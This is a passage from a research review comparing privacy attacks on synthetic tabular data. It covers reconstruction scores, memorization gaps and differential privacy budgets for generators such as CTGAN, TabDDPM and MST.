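| TVAE | 24.1 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 27.6 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 22.1 | 20.3 | 17.6 | 23.5 |
| CTGAN | 21.2 | 19.3 | 18.4 | 24.9 |
| ARF | 20.5 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
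| MST, ε = 0.1 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 15.5 | 16.1 |

The score depends much more on the generator than on which of the good attacks is used. The random forest scores between 16.0% and 52.3% depending on the release, while the three best attacks on any one release are within about three points of each other. CoBP-RA averages 28.2% over all the releases, against 26.5% for the random forest. Its advantage is largest on TVAE, CTGAN and ARF, and it has almost none on MST with heavy noise.

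A data owner who relies on a poor attack can underestimate the risk. On cell suppression, logistic regression scored 17.3%, while a search for the nearest record scored 55.7%. Suppression leaves most real rows unchanged, so a lookup is the best attack on it. Naive Bayes is the best attack on Synthpop but one of the weaker ones on TVAE.

Combining attacks did not help. Even weights tuned on the true answers did no better than CoBP-RA alone. An attacker who knew which attack was right about each person would gain about 11 points over the best single attack, but the attacker can't tell this from the known attributes.

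One feature of Adult inflates all these scores. The table stores education twice, once as a label such as "Bachelors" and once as a number from 1 to 16. The attacker knows the label and has to guess the number, which anybody could look up in the dataset's public documentation. Getting it right for everyone adds

$$\frac{100-100/16}{9}\approx10.4$$

points to the average. Someone with no release at all, who looked up the number and guessed the most common value for everything else, would therefore score about 21%, roughly the random forest's score on CTGAN. This does not mean that CTGAN's release taught the forest nothing, because the forest had to learn the conversion from the synthetic rows and may have gained points elsewhere. But scores near 21% are weak evidence that a release exposes anything sensitive, while TabDDPM's 38.9% cannot come from education alone.

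### The memorization gap

To find out how much of the exposure comes from memorization, Golob and colleagues repeat the attack on a control group. The memorization gap is the difference between the two scores:

$$\Delta=R_{adv}^{\text{training}}-R_{adv}^{\text{control}}$$

The results below are for guessing income in the Adult dataset, with 1,000 training records and an attacker who knows all the other attributes. Each score is the average result of three attacks, which use a random forest, a neural network and a search for the nearest record.

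| Release | Training people | Control group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | +20.0 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | +13.5 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | +13.1 |
| ARF | 65.9 | 63.6 | +2.3 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | +1.6 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | +0.5 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
| TVAE | 63.3 | 63.4 | −0.1 |

TabDDPM and Synthpop are almost equally informative about people outside the training data, with control scores of 72.9% and 72.1%. TabDDPM's score is 13.5 points higher for people in the training data. Although its rows are all synthetic, it exposes these people about as much as rank swapping, which publishes altered copies of their records.

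CTGAN's gap of 0.5 points has a different meaning from Synthpop's 1.6. Guessing at random scores 50%, so the attacker learned almost nothing about anybody's income from CTGAN's release, whether or not the person was in the training data. The release protects people because it has lost the connection between income and everything else. CTGAN did better with 10,000 rows, when a classifier trained on its output predicted real people's incomes 96% as well as one trained on real records. The gaps for individual generators all come from tables of 1,000 rows, so they do not show whether CTGAN also memorizes more at the larger size.

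The small gaps are also uncertain because each comes from only five samples. The 95% confidence interval for Synthpop runs from −2.4 to +5.7 points, which is consistent with some memorization.

Results on another of the benchmark's datasets, Californian housing, suggest that Synthpop does memorize when the columns are continuous. The scores for this dataset are prediction errors, so a lower error on training records than on the control group is a sign of memorization. With a random forest, Synthpop's error was 0.107 on training records and 0.140 on the control group. The difference was almost the same for TabDDPM, with errors of 0.067 and 0.101. Synthpop copies individual values from the real table, and an exact house price points to one record far more often than an income bracket does. The housing result agrees with the Polish survey, in which Synthpop's DiSCO score was more than twice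 as high for people in the fitting data as for the control group. Golob and colleagues' conclusion that diffusion is the only kind of generator that memorizes is therefore too broad.

### When a reconstruction counts as genuine

The memorization gap follows the logic of a theoretical definition by Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024). In *Data Reconstruction*, they asked what separates a real reconstruction from a lucky or trivial one, and found that a fixed baseline does not work. In their example, each picture in a collection is the Mona Lisa with probability one half and otherwise a photo of a random citizen. Someone who blindly guesses that the collection contains the Mona Lisa is almost certain to be right. No attack can beat that baseline, even if it recovers a private citizen's photo.

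Their solution is to make each attacker its own baseline. Let $S$ be the real table, $z$ the attacker's guess after seeing the release, and $T$ a fresh table drawn from the same population. $R(S,z)=1$ means that $z$ is a valid reconstruction of something in $S$. A generator is "Narcissus-resilient" if, for every attacker,

$$\Pr[R(S,z)=1]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(T,z)=1]+\delta$$

where ε and δ set how far apart the two probabilities may be. The Mona Lisa is as likely to be in $T$ as in $S$, so recovering it does not count against the generator. A particular citizen's photo is very unlikely to be in $T$, so an attacker who often recovers such photos breaks the condition. If the table is a list of random bits and the attacker has to name one, the attacker must be right noticeably more than half the time, as in the coin-flip game.

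Differential privacy is a special case of this framework. Using the same reasoning, *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) derives tighter limits on how much an attacker can outperform the baseline when the generator is differentially private.

The memorization gap is a practical substitute for this definition. Measuring it requires new guesses about people who could have been in the table but were not, whereas the definition checks one guess against two tables. The gap also covers only the attacks that somebody ran, while the definition covers every possible attacker, so a small gap from one attack does not rule out memorization. On the housing data, the gap for TabDDPM was 0.001 with ridge regression, 0.034 with a random forest, and 0.112 with CoBP-RA. CoBP-RA was the worst of the three at predicting the hidden values but the best at detecting memorization,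 because it relies on the few synthetic rows nearest to the target.

Cohen and colleagues also propose a test for a single release, when nobody can draw fresh tables. An attack is convincing if a short program can read the release and print a record that no equally short program could print without the release. This test might work for an attacker who recovers dozens of unusual values at once, but it cannot work for one yes/no attribute, because the answer is only one bit long and any program could contain it.

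### Risk levels off near ε = 10

Golob and colleagues tested the six differentially private generators at privacy budgets from ε = 0.1 to ε = 1,000. On Adult, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 added 5.7 to 11.4 points to the average score of three attacks, depending on the generator and the known attributes. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed that average by −0.9 to +3.4 points. They explain that above ε = 10, the noise no longer limits the attacker. MST stores only single columns and a tree of column pairs, so it cannot reveal anything more complicated, however accurately it measures them.

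The hidden attributes behave very differently, as these results for MST show. Each score is an average over five attacks.

| Hidden attribute | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 59.5 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Education as a number | 22.0 | 56.3 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| Relationship (such as husband or wife) | 39.5 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 54.9 |
| Occupation | 8.4 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 12.9 |
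| Average of all nine | 15.8 | 21.5 | 24.4 | 24.9 |

Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, the average rises by 8.6 points, and the numeric education column accounts for 6.4 of them. About three quarters of the measured increase in risk therefore comes from MST learning which number goes with which education label. Income, which people might want to hide, is no better protected at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 1,000. On the health survey, which has no such duplicate column, the random forest's score on MST rose from 42.3% to 44.2% over the whole range of ε, against a baseline of 42.5%.

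So the curve on Adult is a poor guide for choosing a budget, but the levelling-off is well supported, since it occurred with all six generators. The few curves that kept rising did so almost entirely because naive Bayes continued to improve on AIM and PrivateGSD. The random forest's score on the same releases moved by at most a point.

The flat part of the curve also reflects only the attacks that were tested. At ε = 10 the formal guarantee would allow an attacker to win the coin-flip game almost every time, and a better attack might reconstruct more than these did. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that membership inference against MST and PrivateGSD kept improving up to ε = 1,000. Membership inference targets a single yes/no fact about a record, which tiny shifts in a release's counts can reveal, while a reconstruction attack needs the right combination of many values.

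Some private releases were both useful and hard to attack. At ε = 1, a classifier trained on AIM's version of Adult predicted income 98% as well as one trained on real data, and the random forest attack scored 20.9%, slightly less than on CTGAN. On the housing data at ε = 1, however, AIM and MST cut the continuous columns into such noisy bands that a model trained on them predicted house prices no better than guessing the average price.

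### More data helps TabDDPM and hurts suppression

TabDDPM exposes people less as its training table grows. On Adult, the random forest's score fell from 48.6% with 1,000 records to 38.9% with 10,000. On the health survey, it fell from 75.1% with 1,000 records to 47.7% with 100,000, only about five points above the baseline. Golob and colleagues trained TabDDPM for 200,000 steps every time, so with the same batch size, each record in the largest table came up a hundredth as often as each record in the smallest. The network therefore probably had much less opportunity to learn any one record.

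Cell suppression shows the opposite trend. On the health survey, its score rose from 58.6% to 87.1% as the table grew from 1,000 to 100,000 people. In a larger table, more combinations of key attributes reach the minimum of five people, so more real records stay in the release.

TabDDPM's score also falls when the model fails to learn the data. On a 130-column survey of business owners, every attack on TabDDPM scored exactly the baseline of 32.1%. A classifier could tell TabDDPM's synthetic rows from the real ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997.

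### Which attributes the attacker knows

Knowing more attributes usually helps the attacker, but less than one might expect. On Adult, the random forest's score over all releases rose from 12.5% with three known attributes to 28.0% with six, then only to 30.7% with ten. Each score averages the five attributes that stay hidden in all three cases. One of these is education as a number, which the attacker can work out from the education label. That label is among the six known attributes but not the three. A gain of 78 points on education alone would raise the average by about 15.5 points, so the added label could explain most of the increase from three known attributes to six.

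Golob and colleagues conclude that which attributes the attacker knows matters more than how many. With six demographic attributes, the random forest scored 24.2% on the remaining hidden ones (capital gains, capital losses and income). With six others, mostly about work, it scored 27.8%. But the second set includes a survey weight with 8,477 different values, which hardly any attacker would know and which nearly identifies a person's row in a release that keeps real records. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that occupation and working hours help an attacker more. On the health survey, the demographic set gave the higher score, 33.6% against 29.6%.

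### Unusual people are more exposed under TabDDPM

Golob and colleagues also checked whether everyone faces the same risk. They used an algorithm to pick the 10% of people with the most unusual known attributes, then compared their average score with everyone else's. Under TabDDPM, the unusual group's average was 3.4 times as high, though a second breakdown in the same paper gives 2.6 for the same attack, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Under Synthpop, the ratio was about 1, which suggests that unusual people are not inherently easier to guess.

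TabDDPM's score for American Indians and Alaska Natives, about 1% of the data, was seven times as high as for white people. Few synthetic rows share their combination of known attributes, so an attacker can trace those rows to a single person. Cell suppression protects this group by deleting most of its records, and the group's score was 4.1%, compared with 29.8% for white people and 61.0% for Black people. MST's scores varied much less between groups. All these scores weight each person's values by how rare they are, so only the comparisons between groups have a clear meaning.

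These ratios have no control group, so they cannot distinguish memorization of unusual people from patterns that would also expose similar people outside the data. They still show why a data owner should look beyond the average score, since a TabDDPM release could have an acceptable average and badly expose a few hundred people.

A membership attack might not find the same people as a reconstruction attack. Golob and colleagues ranked TabDDPM's 10,000 training records in two ways, by how close the nearest synthetic row was and by how well the reconstruction attack worked. The two rankings put 3,269 people in opposite halves. Those flagged only by the distance ranking were mostly typical people with rare hidden values, and the release contained near-copies of their records. Those flagged only by the reconstruction attack were more often unusual, with no copy in the release.

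### Fidelity and distance scores are poor substitutes

Better data tended to be riskier in this benchmark, but there were large exceptions, so an owner can't reliably estimate the risk from a standard quality score, even though it takes less work to calculate than running fourteen attacks. Cell suppression, TabDDPM and Synthpop were almost equally good at reproducing single columns and pairs of columns, and classifiers trained on their output predicted income equally well. But the random forest attack scored 52.3% on cell suppression, 38.9% on TabDDPM and 28.8% on Synthpop. PrivBayes at ε = 1,000 matched the single columns about as closely as a second sample of real people would, but the attack scored only 19.3% on it, lower than on CTGAN.

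Many companies use a different check, which measures how close synthetic records are to real ones. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, reviewed twelve vendors of synthetic data and found that six did not offer differential privacy and relied on checks of this kind. The three most common scores are:

- *Identical match share*: the proportion of synthetic records that exactly match a training record.
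- *Distance to closest record*: how far each record is from its nearest training record.
- *Nearest neighbour distance ratio*: that distance divided by the distance to the second-nearest training record.

For each score, the owner repeats the calculation with held-out real records in place of the synthetic ones. The release passes if it is no closer to the training data than the held-out records are. For the two distance scores, the usual test compares only the 5th percentile.

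A release can pass all three tests and still expose people. Suppose the owner has 10,000 training records, and 1% of the held-out records exactly match a training record. A release of the same size can then contain 100 exact copies and pass the first test. The other two tests use the 5th percentile of the distances, which 100 very close records need not change. The copied records could belong to the 100 most unusual people in the table. Ganev and De Cristofaro give one example in which a release reproduces every outlier in a simple two-column dataset.

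The tests themselves also leak information. An attacker who can submit any table for testing can compare the results with and without a guessed record. If the share of identical matches changes, the guess was right. The full attack, ReconSyn, draws many synthetic tables from one fitted generator, uses the test results to find exact matches, and then searches around the near misses. It recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data for generators including CTGAN, PrivBayes and MST. Differential privacy in the generator did not prevent this, because the tests use the real records without adding noise.

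ReconSyn assumes a much stronger attacker than someone who downloads a single table, because it needs repeated access to both the generator and the tests. Its success rate is therefore weak evidence of how much one published file leaks. The attack still shows that passing the tests doesn't guarantee privacy, and that giving users access to the tests creates a new way to attack the data.

Lookup scores can mislead too. Golob and colleagues calculated a simplified version of an older risk score that counts matching records with a correct and rare hidden value. Rank swapping looked safer than Synthpop and TVAE on this score, even though it had a memorization gap of 13.1 points and they had no clear gap.

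### What the benchmark leaves out

All fourteen attacks use only the released synthetic data. An attacker who also had the fitted model could probably do better, just as the membership attack on TabDDPM did better with access to the network.

CTGAN is the only GAN in the benchmark, and it ran with default settings, so its low scores are weak evidence about WGAN-GP or other GANs. In the hospital study, two GANs that both used a Wasserstein loss had the highest and the lowest attribute risk at the same centre. The six generators with differential privacy all work from noisy counts, and nobody yet knows whether the risk also levels off for neural networks trained with DP-SGD.

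The benchmark also has no language models, which can generate tables after training on real rows written as text. Golob and colleagues note that these models have a large capacity and, like TabDDPM, train directly on individual records. They suggest measuring a model's memorization gap before releasing data from it.

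## Why the scores differ between generators

CTGAN was the safest of four generators on the London smart-meter data but the second riskiest of four on the British census. The table compares the six main studies. Its fourth column gives the score and what an attacker gets without any information about individual targets.

| Study | Records | Generators | Score and uninformed result | Control group | CTGAN's place |
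|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart meters (Catarino and colleagues) | 1,117 | CTGAN, WGAN-GP, diffusion, Gaussian noise | PRS, about 0.15 | None | Safest of four |
| British census (Little and colleagues) | 104,267 | Synthpop, CTGAN, DataSynthesizer, TableGAN | TCAP, 0.44 | None | Second riskiest of four |
| Hospitals (Yan and colleagues) | 20,499 and 188,743 | Five GANs, independent sampling | Weighted F1, varies with disease frequency | None for this attack | Not tested |
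| Income and credit (Yavo and colleagues) | 30,000 to 70,000 | CTGAN, TVAE | Balanced accuracy, 0.5 for yes/no attributes | All targets are outside the training data | Level with TVAE and, for income, with real records |
| Coin-flip game (Annamalai and colleagues) | 1,000 | RAP, BayNet, CTGAN and others | Share of correct guesses, 50% | The coin flip does the same job | At chance, like independent sampling |
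| Benchmark (Golob and colleagues) | 1,000 to 100,000 | Eleven generators, two methods that edit real records | $R_{adv}$, 10.5% on Adult and 42.5% on the health survey | Yes, in a separate test | Second safest of five without differential privacy, on 10,000 Adult records |

These scores can't be pooled, even after subtracting an uninformed attacker's score, because the attackers have to guess very different things. In the London data, the hidden attribute can almost be calculated from the known ones, while in the coin-flip game it is unrelated to them. Ranks can't be pooled either, because they depend on which other generators were in the study. On the London data, for example, CTGAN was compared with Gaussian noise, which produces slightly altered records of real households.

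There is one pattern, though. CTGAN looks safest when it has only about 1,000 records to learn from.

### Small tables and lost links

CTGAN did not preserve the link between the known attributes and the hidden one in the smart-meter data. The same happened when Golob and colleagues fitted it to 1,000 Adult records, and attackers guessing people's incomes scored about 51%, barely better than chance.

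Yavo and colleagues also attacked income in Adult through CTGAN's synthetic data, and their attacker reached 73% to 75%, as good as with real records. In the other study, the attacker learned almost nothing, even though the generator, dataset and hidden attribute were the same. The two results are on the same scale because $R_{adv}$ is essentially balanced accuracy for a yes/no attribute.

The two studies differ in at least two ways. Yavo and colleagues tuned CTGAN until its output supported good predictions, and they had tens of thousands of records. Hermsen and Mandal examined the effect of table size in *Privacy and Utility Evaluation of Synthetic Tabular Data for Machine Learning*. They trained CTGAN on Adult for 300 passes over the data and produced a synthetic table after every ten passes. They then trained classifiers on each table and tested them on held-out real records. CTGAN converged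 with about 10,000 records but not with about 1,000. They conclude that results for CTGAN on 1,000 records are unreliable and criticise Stadler and colleagues for using tables of that size.

This doesn't prove that CTGAN needs 10,000 records, because training for longer on the small table might have worked as well. With CTGAN's usual batch size of 500, 300 passes over 1,000 records take about 600 training steps, while 300 passes over 10,000 records take 6,000.

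CTGAN is more likely to fail on a small table, but there is some evidence that tuning can sometimes prevent this. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data*, Fantino, Rondina and colleagues (2026) tuned CTGAN's training settings, including the number of passes, to get the most useful output. On COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, classifiers trained on CTGAN's output did at least as well as those trained on real records, even though there were only about 1,800 training records. On a German credit table with 800 training records, the classifiers trained on CTGAN's output did noticeably worse than those trained on real records.

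The British census, at the other extreme, has 104,267 records, so CTGAN's usual settings give roughly 62,000 training steps. The attack on the resulting synthetic data closed 41% of the gap between the baseline guess and certainty.

The coin-flip game also used 1,000 records, but its result needs a different explanation because the data contained no link for CTGAN to lose. CTGAN's counts for small groups were too inaccurate for the attack to work, but even a well-trained CTGAN might have scored close to 50%. Running the game on a larger table would help show whether it would.

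The benchmark's health survey is the clearest test of how size affects the score, because the attack and the generators stay the same. The table gives the random forest's score in percent.

| Release | 1,000 records | 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | 42.5 | 42.2 |
| CTGAN | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| ARF | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| TVAE | 45.2 | 45.1 |
| Synthpop | 46.9 | 47.3 |
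| TabDDPM | 75.1 | 47.7 |

With 1,000 records, the five generators' scores span 33 points. With 100,000, they span less than three, and CTGAN, which was no better than the baseline in the small test, scores at the same level as TVAE. The choice of generator therefore appears to matter much more in the small test than in the large one. The attributes in this survey are hard to predict from each other, so the scores may be closer together here than on other data.

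Size does not explain all of the difference between generators. On 10,000 records from the Arizona census, which has 25 columns, a classifier trained on CTGAN's output did only 71% as well as one trained on real data, compared with 99% for Synthpop and 102% for TabDDPM.

### Which links a generator keeps

A release can be useful in general and still lack the link that an attacker needs. For example, among the six generators with differential privacy that Golob and colleagues tested, MST was the riskiest on Adult at every budget from ε = 3 upwards. But on the health survey, AIM and PrivateGSD were the riskiest, with average scores of about 48% at ε = 1,000, compared with 45% for MST.

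The scores depend on how the columns in each dataset are related. In the Adult dataset, MST's tree always includes the link between the two education columns, and that link accounts for essentially all of MST's lead over PrivateGSD. The health survey instead has many weak links between yes/no answers. MST's tree can include only a few of them, while AIM and PrivateGSD preserve more.

PrivSyn's low score is harder to explain. At ε = 1,000 it reproduced single columns and pairs of columns well, yet the random forest scored only 19.5% on it, compared with 25.4% on MST. Golob and colleagues suspect, but did not directly test, that its rows seldom contain plausible combinations of values across three or more columns, because PrivSyn matches only pairs.

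Utility therefore explains only part of the difference between generators. Across nine methods on 10,000 Adult records, the rank correlation between utility and the random forest's score was 0.63. With so few methods, even that correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

### Why diffusion might memorize more than a GAN

TabDDPM's network trains directly on people's records, while CTGAN's generator network does not. This may explain why the memorization gap on 1,000 Adult records was 13.5 points for TabDDPM and 0.5 for CTGAN.

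However, the two generators also received very different amounts of training. TabDDPM trained for 200,000 steps, over 300 times as many as CTGAN's usual settings give on a table of that size. TabDDPM's network was also large for a table of 1,000 people, with about 4.2 million weights between its hidden layers. CTGAN had learned so little about income that it had hardly any chance to memorize anything.

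TVAE is a better test of whether training directly on real records matters, because it does so while sharing CTGAN's encoding. On the same 1,000 records, it learned much more about the population than CTGAN, with a control-group score of 63.4% against 50.7%, but its memorization gap was −0.1 points. Training directly on real records is therefore not enough to cause measurable memorization, at least with a short training run.

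Golob and colleagues attribute TabDDPM's memorization to its capacity. They draw on earlier work that extracted training examples from large image and language models, and argue that a high-capacity generator memorizes individuals with rare combinations of attributes. Their argument relies on analogy, since they did not train TabDDPM at different sizes on the same table.

They also found that greater capacity is not enough to raise risk scores. For the 130-column business survey, they roughly doubled the width of TabDDPM's hidden layers and extended training to 300,000 steps. With 1,000 training records, these changes should have favoured memorization, but TabDDPM failed to learn the data and every attack scored exactly the baseline. A generator probably has to reproduce the columns reasonably well before an attacker can recover information about individuals from them.

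The difference in scores may also come from how often each record is repeated in training. TabDDPM's score on the health survey fell as the table grew and each record came up less often. But a larger table also contains more people who resemble any given person, which makes it easier to learn a general pattern than to memorize individuals. Training on the same 1,000 records for different lengths of time would separate the two effects.

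### Evidence that GANs also memorize

Alshantti and colleagues designed attacks to find records that a GAN has memorized, though they acknowledge the common argument that GANs are safer because no synthetic row corresponds to a particular real one. The attacker assumes that a GAN will produce many near-copies of a memorized record, and so looks for synthetic rows with many close synthetic neighbours. In a stronger version, an evolutionary search then moves the chosen rows closer to their neighbours and makes their other values fit the label that a classifier predicts.

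Reportedly, attackers can pick out rows that probably represent memorized records, and the search increases the risk further. The threat also grows considerably if the attacker knows which generator the owner used or can query it. This evidence concerns recovering whole records, not guessing a known person's hidden attribute. A dense cluster of synthetic rows can form because many real people are alike, not only because the generator memorized a record.

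Hermsen and Mandal used a membership attack to find signs of memorization in CTGAN. Their attacker tries to tell whether a set of 50 people was in the training data, which is easier than testing one person. The attack worked consistently on a set of outliers when CTGAN had trained on about 10,000 records from the Adult dataset, but the results varied widely on randomly chosen sets.

The results of attacks on single records are more reassuring. Fantino and colleagues ran four kinds of membership attack on CTGAN, TVAE and CTAB-GAN+, a later version of CTGAN, and repeated the experiments on 30 random splits of each dataset. The AUC was always below 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Poor synthetic data can't explain the result on COMPAS, where CTGAN's output was useful. Giomi and colleagues likewise found a very low inference risk for CTGAN on Adult despite its high utility.

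These results suggest that GANs memorize little on average but can still expose unusual people. This may be because the generator network never receives real rows, but that is still a conjecture. Testing it would require comparing a GAN and a diffusion model with similar capacity and training on the same records.

### Generators that reuse real values

The evidence is stronger for generators that build rows directly from real ones. Fantino and colleagues included Mixup, which blends two real records in random proportions, much as SMOTE does. Its membership AUC reached 0.8 on the credit data, and it had the best utility of the four generators because a blend of two real records keeps most of the structure of both. The reconstruction attacks on SMOTE and rank swapping support the same conclusion, and they measure attribute reconstruction directly.

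For Synthpop, which copies single values, the evidence of memorization was clear for Californian house prices but not for income brackets. If this is because an exact price identifies a single record, rounding the prices before fitting Synthpop should shrink the gap, which would be easy to test.

### What happens as CTGAN trains

Hermsen and Mandal also measured how close CTGAN's synthetic records came to real ones at each stage of training. They counted a synthetic record as too close if it was nearer to a real record than real records are to each other. Early in training, few records were too close, but the data were of little use. The share of records that were too close and the usefulness of the data then rose together until about 100 to 150 passes, when both levelled off. By the end, almost a quarter of the synthetic records were too close.

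The membership attack on the outliers also stabilised after about 150 passes. Doubling the training to 300 passes brought no obvious increase in either measure of risk. At least in this range, training length seems to affect CTGAN's risk mainly by determining whether the generator has learned the data yet.

Neither measure involves hidden attributes. The closeness score also lacks a comparison with held-out people, so it can't distinguish memorization from learning. As a generator gets better at producing realistic records, its rows will come closer to those of real people, including people who weren't in its training data.

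Hermsen and Mandal repeated the experiment with differential privacy, adding different amounts of noise to the training of CTGAN's critic:

| Noise setting | Approximate ε | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | Learns slowly; classifiers 5 to 10 points worse than with ordinary CTGAN |
| 1 | 15 | Learns slowly to a reasonable level |
| 3 | 5 | Training collapses from the start |
| 5 | 2 | Training collapses from the start |

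In the two usable cases, fewer than 10% of synthetic records were too close to real ones, and the attack on outliers mostly failed. Part of this improvement may arise because noise slows learning and the researchers gave every version the same number of training passes. A fairer comparison would match the two generators on utility before attacking them. At the stricter privacy budgets, a low risk score would mean very little, because a generator whose training has collapsed cannot reveal much about the real records.

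### Changing one part of a generator

Xu and colleagues removed CTGAN's components one at a time, but they measured only how useful the data remained and ran no attacks, so each component's effect on risk has to be inferred. For instance, CTGAN oversamples rare values, which could make patients with rare diseases easier to memorize. Refitting CTGAN without oversampling and attacking those patients again would test this.

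Encoding clearly affects quality. Hermsen and Mandal trained a classifier to tell CTGAN's output from real Adult records, and CTGAN scored 0.21 on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 0.25 (worst possible). The score fell to 0.04 after they removed the columns for capital gains and losses, which have long tails. CTAB-GAN+ encodes such columns differently, yet Fantino and colleagues found that membership attacks worked no better on it than on CTGAN. This comparison is only suggestive because the two generators also differ in other ways.

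A generator that misses part of the data can also get misleading scores. On COMPAS, TVAE's records covered only part of the real population. Fantino and colleagues attribute this to posterior collapse, in which the term that keeps the encoder's output close to a standard normal distribution dominates training, so the model largely ignores its input. TVAE's release looked risky on two standard closeness scores, but membership attacks on it barely worked. TableGAN's census release had a similar defect, since it contained no divorced people, and its reconstruction score was low.

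Nasution changed one choice at a time and measured the risk to hidden attributes. The generators all turn noise into compressed records, and they share the same autoencoder, network design and limit of 10,000 training passes. What varies first is the quantity that the network learns to predict. At time $t$, the network receives a mixture

$$z_t=\alpha_t z_1+\sigma_t z_0$$

of a real compressed record $z_1$ and random noise $z_0$, with known weights $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$. It can learn to predict the noise, the finished record, the direction of travel from one to the other, or the score (the direction in which the data become denser). In theory the choice makes no difference. Given a perfect prediction of the noise, for example, simple algebra recovers the record:

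$$z_1=\frac{z_t-\sigma_t z_0}{\alpha_t}$$

Predictions always contain some error in practice, and dividing by $\alpha_t$ magnifies it near the start of generation, when $\alpha_t$ is close to zero. With $\alpha_t=0.01$ and $\sigma_t=0.99$, an error of 0.01 in the predicted noise becomes an error of 0.99 in the record.

This is probably one reason the choice of what the network predicts mattered in the experiment. Networks that predicted the direction or the finished record generally produced more useful data, but with a higher attribute risk. Those that predicted the noise or the score tended to produce less useful data with a lower risk. Knowing that a generator is a diffusion model is therefore not enough to explain its risk score, because models that are equivalent in theory can behave differently.

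Nasution also varied the number of steps used to generate the records, from 4 to 1,024, without retraining the network. Utility rose sharply up to about 32 steps and then levelled off, but risk kept rising. Going beyond the default of 100 steps therefore adds risk but little utility. The extra risk might come from memorized details that appear only when the network uses many steps, or from general patterns that the utility score misses. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no control group.

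### Default settings and chance

Many of these comparisons test a software package's default settings as much as its method. Little and colleagues used defaults for all four census generators, and the benchmark used them for CTGAN, TVAE and ARF. Nasution also left most settings for CTGAN and TVAE at their defaults and took the results for TabDDPM from an earlier paper. Studies that tune their generators, such as those by Yavo and colleagues and Fantino and colleagues, usually tune for utility. This strengthens the general patterns that an attacker can use, so a tuned generator will often look riskier than it would with default settings.

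The smart-meter study shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the generation method from the effect of training. WGAN-GP scored far higher than CTGAN, which might be because it trained on about five times as many batches. But the diffusion model scored higher still with half as many batches as WGAN-GP, so the amount of training can't explain the whole ranking.

Differences of a few points between generators may be due to chance when they come from one run each. The smart-meter scores come from a single release of each kind per generator, and the hospital scores come from each GAN's better runs. Golob and colleagues repeated the whole process on five separate samples, and some results varied widely. ARF's memorization gap averaged 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.2 to +7.8. PrivBayes was also erratic at large privacy budgets, because it learns a different network of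 columns from each sample. At ε = 300, one of the five samples gave a release that was much harder to attack, and the confidence interval widened to ±5.4 points, compared with less than ±0.5 for MST.
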